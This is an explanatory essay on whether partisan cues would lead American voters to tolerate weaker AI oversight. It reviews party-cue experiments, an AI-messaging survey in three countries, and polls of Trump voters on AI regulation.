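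### A voter who weighs party against oversight

Suppose a voter prefers her party's candidate to the opponent by 10 units, leaving AI aside. Her party then weakens an oversight rule that the other party would have kept, which she counts as a loss of 4 units. She still prefers her own candidate by 6 units, so she stays loyal. A second voter values the rule just as much but prefers the party's candidate by only 3 units, so the 4-unit loss is enough to make this voter defect.

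If AI oversight became a partisan issue, the party's advantage might grow, because the voter would have one more reason to dislike the other side. The perceived loss might also shrink, because leaders the voter trusts would say the rule was useless. The table shows these changes for the second voter, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Party advantage | Perceived loss | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
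| Before partisan coding | 3 | 4 | Defects |
| Only attachment to the party grows | 5 | 4 | Stays loyal |
| Only the perceived loss shrinks | 3 | 2 | Stays loyal |
| Both change | 5 | 2 | Stays loyal |

If only the voter's attachment to the party grows, they still want the rule as much as before but forgive the party for weakening it. If only the loss they see in weakening the rule shrinks, they have partly changed their mind about the rule and hold its weakening against the party less. The vote would be the same in both cases, so election results couldn't show which change had occurred.

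Partisan coding could also make voters see weaker oversight as a greater loss. If strict oversight became part of Democratic identity, a Democratic voter might count its weakening as a loss of 8 units instead of 4, and a Democratic president who loosened the rules would lose supporters who would once have stayed. Partisan coding is therefore more likely to make voters tolerate weaker oversight in a party known for light regulation than in one known for strict rules.

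Primaries are different because all the candidates belong to the same party. No candidate has a party advantage, so even a small loss of support could decide someone's vote.

### Republicans who followed Trump in both directions

A Republican voter who agrees with a Republican president may be following him or may share his conservative views. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) could separate the two because Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on policy. They told some people about a liberal statement and others about a conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to accept his position, whether it was liberal or conservative.

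The same two political scientists, Barber and Pope, repeated the test with 20 issues during the 2018 midterm elections (*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, 2023). They first asked 978 people how much they cared about each issue, and a few weeks later asked the same people for their positions. For each question, they randomly assigned each person to read that Trump held the liberal position, to read that he held the conservative one, or to read nothing about him.

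The researchers scored support for the liberal position as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. On this scale, an effect of 0.20 is equivalent to 10 in every 100 people switching sides. The table shows how far Republicans moved in the direction of Trump's cue, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trump's position | Republicans who cared "not at all" about the issue | Republicans who cared "very much" |
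|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) |
| Conservative | 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.20) | 0.18 (0.10 to 0.27) |

Caring about an issue made Republicans somewhat less likely to follow Trump away from the party's usual position, but more likely to follow him towards it. Even the largest effect was equivalent to only 16 in 100 people changing sides, so most Republicans did not change their position.

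The role of importance is less certain than the effect of the cue. The confidence intervals in each row overlap. Only 3 percent of answers were "not at all", so the figures for that level depend heavily on the straight line the researchers fitted through all five levels of importance.

Loosening rules on business fits the Republican Party's usual position. If voters treat AI like the issues in this experiment, Republicans who care a lot about it might follow Trump towards weaker oversight more readily than those who don't. Democrats who care about AI should be harder to move in that direction, because their party usually favours regulation.

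Both predictions are open to doubt. Most Republicans dislike regulation in general but already make an exception for AI, so weaker AI rules may not feel like their party's natural position. The survey also measured how much people cared about an issue, not why, and a Republican who cares about AI out of fear may react differently from one who cares because of a job in the industry. The prediction about Democrats is even weaker. The 2023 study used only Trump as the leader. The earlier one found that Democrats responded to Barack Obama's positions, but the evidence for Trump was stronger. Barber and Pope also say they can't tell how much of the effect came from Trump himself and how much from his party.

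### Whether party cues drown out arguments

A party cue would damage oversight more if it also made voters ignore good arguments. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this in 2013, using oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposal to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. They varied the strength of the arguments for and against each policy. They told some people that the parties were far apart and internally united, and others that the parties were closer together, with members of each on both sides.

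People moved towards their own party's position only when they read that the parties were polarized, according to a summary in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026). The strength of the arguments made less difference to people who read this, yet they felt more confident in their opinions.

AI oversight currently looks more like the version in which the parties are less divided, because Republican leaders disagree about it. If Druckman and colleagues are right, Republican voters should still respond to arguments about AI rules, but would respond less if the party's leaders united against the rules.

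A larger and more recent experiment challenges part of this. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. The researchers told some people that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, disagreed with the message. The leader's position influenced opinions, often more than the message did, but the message was just as persuasive when people knew their leader disagreed with it.

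This difference affects how much a good argument can help defend an AI rule. Suppose a president opposes mandatory testing, which lowers support for it among the president's voters by 10 points, while a good argument for testing raises support by 6. Support falls by 4 points if the two effects add together, but by the full 10 if the president's position makes voters ignore the argument.

The newer study is better evidence on this question because it covered many more issues. Druckman and colleagues tested only two issues and divided their participants among 26 conditions, the smallest with only 44 people. If answers on their seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error for a comparison between two groups of that size would be about 0.6 points. But both experiments gave people the opposing argument to read. Outside an experiment, Republicans or Democrats who rely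 on news outlets that favor their party may never see it.

Pate and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2013 study and three related ones with language models in place of human participants. The models, most of them small and now old, did not respond as people had. This is a reason not to use such models as substitutes for voters, but it isn't evidence against the original findings about people.

Two of the other studies they describe suggest when party loyalty has more or less influence. In one, about a 2007 energy law, Toby Bolsen, Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook found that people agreed more with their party when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation. In the other, about fracking and carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon), Bolsen and Druckman found that politicized claims about the science reduced support for these technologies, but warnings and corrections helped restore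 it. Advocates of AI oversight may be able to limit the damage from a misleading partisan claim if they respond quickly.

A party's cues also weaken when people in the party give conflicting information, as in an experiment by Alexander Agadjanian that Barber and Pope cite. Florida Republicans heard similarly conflicting views on AI from their leaders in 2026.

Voters also respond to the other party's positions. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments on an imaginary free trade agreement, a subject about as technical as AI testing. People became less supportive when they learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. The effect of the other party's support fits Merkley and Stecula's findings on climate change.

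### The missing experiment on AI rules

No published experiment appears to have randomly told people which party supports an AI rule and then measured their own support for it. Evidence about how party cues would affect opinions on AI oversight therefore comes from other topics.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested whether partisans would discount bad behaviour by their own side. Researchers told some Americans about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively and others about Republican candidates doing so. They also asked about AI regulation and a temporary ban on developing powerful AI systems. In one group of 1,477 people, who rated Republicans far more favourably than Democrats, about 41 percent supported the ban. However, the experiment did not vary which party wanted to regulate AI.

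In August 2026, Siyu Wang of Villanova University registered a trial titled *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026). Wang planned to recruit 600 to 800 people and ask what they expected from AI. A computer would then randomly assign them to reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. Afterwards they would divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI, and give their views on economic inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination.

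If the reflection changes people's answers, politicians may be able to change what voters want from AI policy by appealing to a different part of their identity. The trial was due to end on 1 November. Its registry entry, last updated in September, contains no results.

With 200 to 267 people in each group, Wang's trial could miss modest effects. Wang estimates that it could reliably detect a difference between two groups if the difference was at least about a quarter of a standard deviation. A difference in how the reflection affects two kinds of people would have to be about twice as large. The trial doesn't vary party cues, and none of its four policy areas directly concerns the power to test an AI model or shut it down.

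Another registered experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, ran in June 2026. It varied the videos people watched and the information they received about capital, and measured support for AI regulation among other outcomes.

A party-cue experiment on AI rules would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe a testing requirement to Republicans and tell a random half that Trump opposed it. If about half of Republicans supported the requirement without that cue, 390 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect, which is roughly the effect Trump's positions had in 2018 on Republicans who cared very much about an issue. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,570 people in each group. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with Democrats and a Democratic leader.

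### Political speeches about AI in three countries

The largest experiment on political messages about AI used a politician without a party. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

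The experiment randomly assigned people to read nothing or one of three statements about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. People had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing.

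Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
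| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The statements tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, while the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share who chose the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces polarization and makes people less willing to act, which may explain why parties had not emphasized the issue more.

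The politician had no party, so "politicizing" has a narrow meaning here. Readers had no reason to treat the speech as coming from their own side or the other, and their reactions did not differ significantly by ideology or country. The results suggest that political talk about AI does not by itself divide people. They don't show what would happen if Trump gave the optimistic speech and a leading Democrat gave the pessimistic one. Voters may also already hold partisan views, since the survey Dolan describes found that beliefs about AI and jobs followed party lines.

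When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again between December 2024 and January 2025, they found no remaining difference in demand for intervention. However, a single speech by an unknown politician is a weak influence, and Trump was elected and the German government fell between the two surveys. Real party leaders can repeat a message for years, as they did on climate change.

The experiment measured what people did as well as what they said. Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent signed one on the website Change.org, which took only a few clicks.

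### Would Trump voters punish a Republican over AI?

Toscano and Stone came closer to testing whether voters forgive their own party on AI. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies and published the results in January 2026. Besides a national sample, they recruited larger groups in Michigan, a swing state, and in five Republican-led states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah.

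Each person considered a Democratic or Republican candidate for their district in 2026, with the party chosen at random. The candidate held one of three positions, also chosen at random:

- making AI companies liable for harm to children
- limiting state regulation of AI
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres

People then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to support the candidate. The score was the percentage who said "more likely" minus the percentage who said "less likely," so 30 percent "more likely" and 45 percent "less likely" would give a score of −15.

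Trump voters favoured Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, both nationally and in all six states. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who supported preemption, but those in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024 strongly opposed such candidates, while those in the states where he did worst favoured them. A candidate's support for faster power plant permits had little effect on Republican voters.

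Toscano and Stone had expected Trump voters in Democratic and closely divided states to stay loyal because they would prefer any Republican to a Democrat. This matches the example of the voter with a 10-unit party advantage. In a safe Republican state, a voter can reject one Republican with less fear of helping Democrats win control.

The difference may also arise because voters care who writes their state's laws. Preemption would free a Republican in California from AI laws written by Democrats, but it would stop a Republican legislature in Utah from passing its own. If so, the two groups may differ over which politicians they trust rather than how strict AI rules should be. Chance could also explain the difference, because the researchers divided the country into these groups only after noticing that Republicans in their six chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere. Comparisons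 chosen this way are more likely to turn up differences that disappear in a new survey.

The institute has a stake in the results because it has publicly warned against preemption. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. Random assignment protects the comparison between candidates from some kinds of bias, but not from a slanted description of their positions.

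The Institute for Family Studies' summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, goes further than the full report. It says that supporting rapid AI development is politically damaging for Republicans, especially in Republican states. But Republicans nationally were close to neutral on two of the three positions, and some favoured candidates who backed preemption.

Even an accurate score does not predict votes, because a person whose chance of voting Republican falls from 99 to 95 percent can truthfully answer "less likely" and will still almost certainly do so. The researchers advise taking these answers "with a grain of salt." People also learned only one thing about the candidate besides party, which gave AI far more weight than it would have in a real campaign. When Graham and Svolik gave people fuller descriptions of two candidates, few abandoned their own party.

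None of the three positions was about testing frontier models or keeping the ability to shut them down. Voters may care less about those issues than about harm to children.

### Trump's closest supporters and his other voters

In a Politico poll in May 2026, about three-quarters of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the government either to regulate AI strictly or to set broad principles for companies to work out. These options differ a great deal, because a company could satisfy a broad principle without letting any outsider inspect its models. Forty-two percent of Trump voters said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and the same share said the opposite.

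Among Trump voters in the poll who did not identify with his MAGA movement, 54 percent would put safe and well-regulated AI first even if China developed the technology faster. MAGA voters split evenly between safety and speed, at 42 percent each. They were also more likely than his other voters to say his administration had done enough to make sure the United States leads on AI, by 55 percent to 43 percent.

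Barber and Pope similarly found that strong Republicans and people who approved of Trump were among the most likely to adopt his positions. But some people may have joined the movement because they already wanted the United States to compete harder with China, and the two groups may also differ in age or education.

Whatever the cause, the Trump voters most inclined to put AI safety first are probably also the least attached to him. They see more to lose from weaker oversight and less to gain from a Republican win, so they are the most likely to defect if a Republican weakens oversight and they hear about it. There may not be many of them, but they could still decide a close race. If a Republican would otherwise win a district by 3 points, 2 voters in every 100 switching to the Democrat would reverse the result, because each switch changes the margin by two votes.
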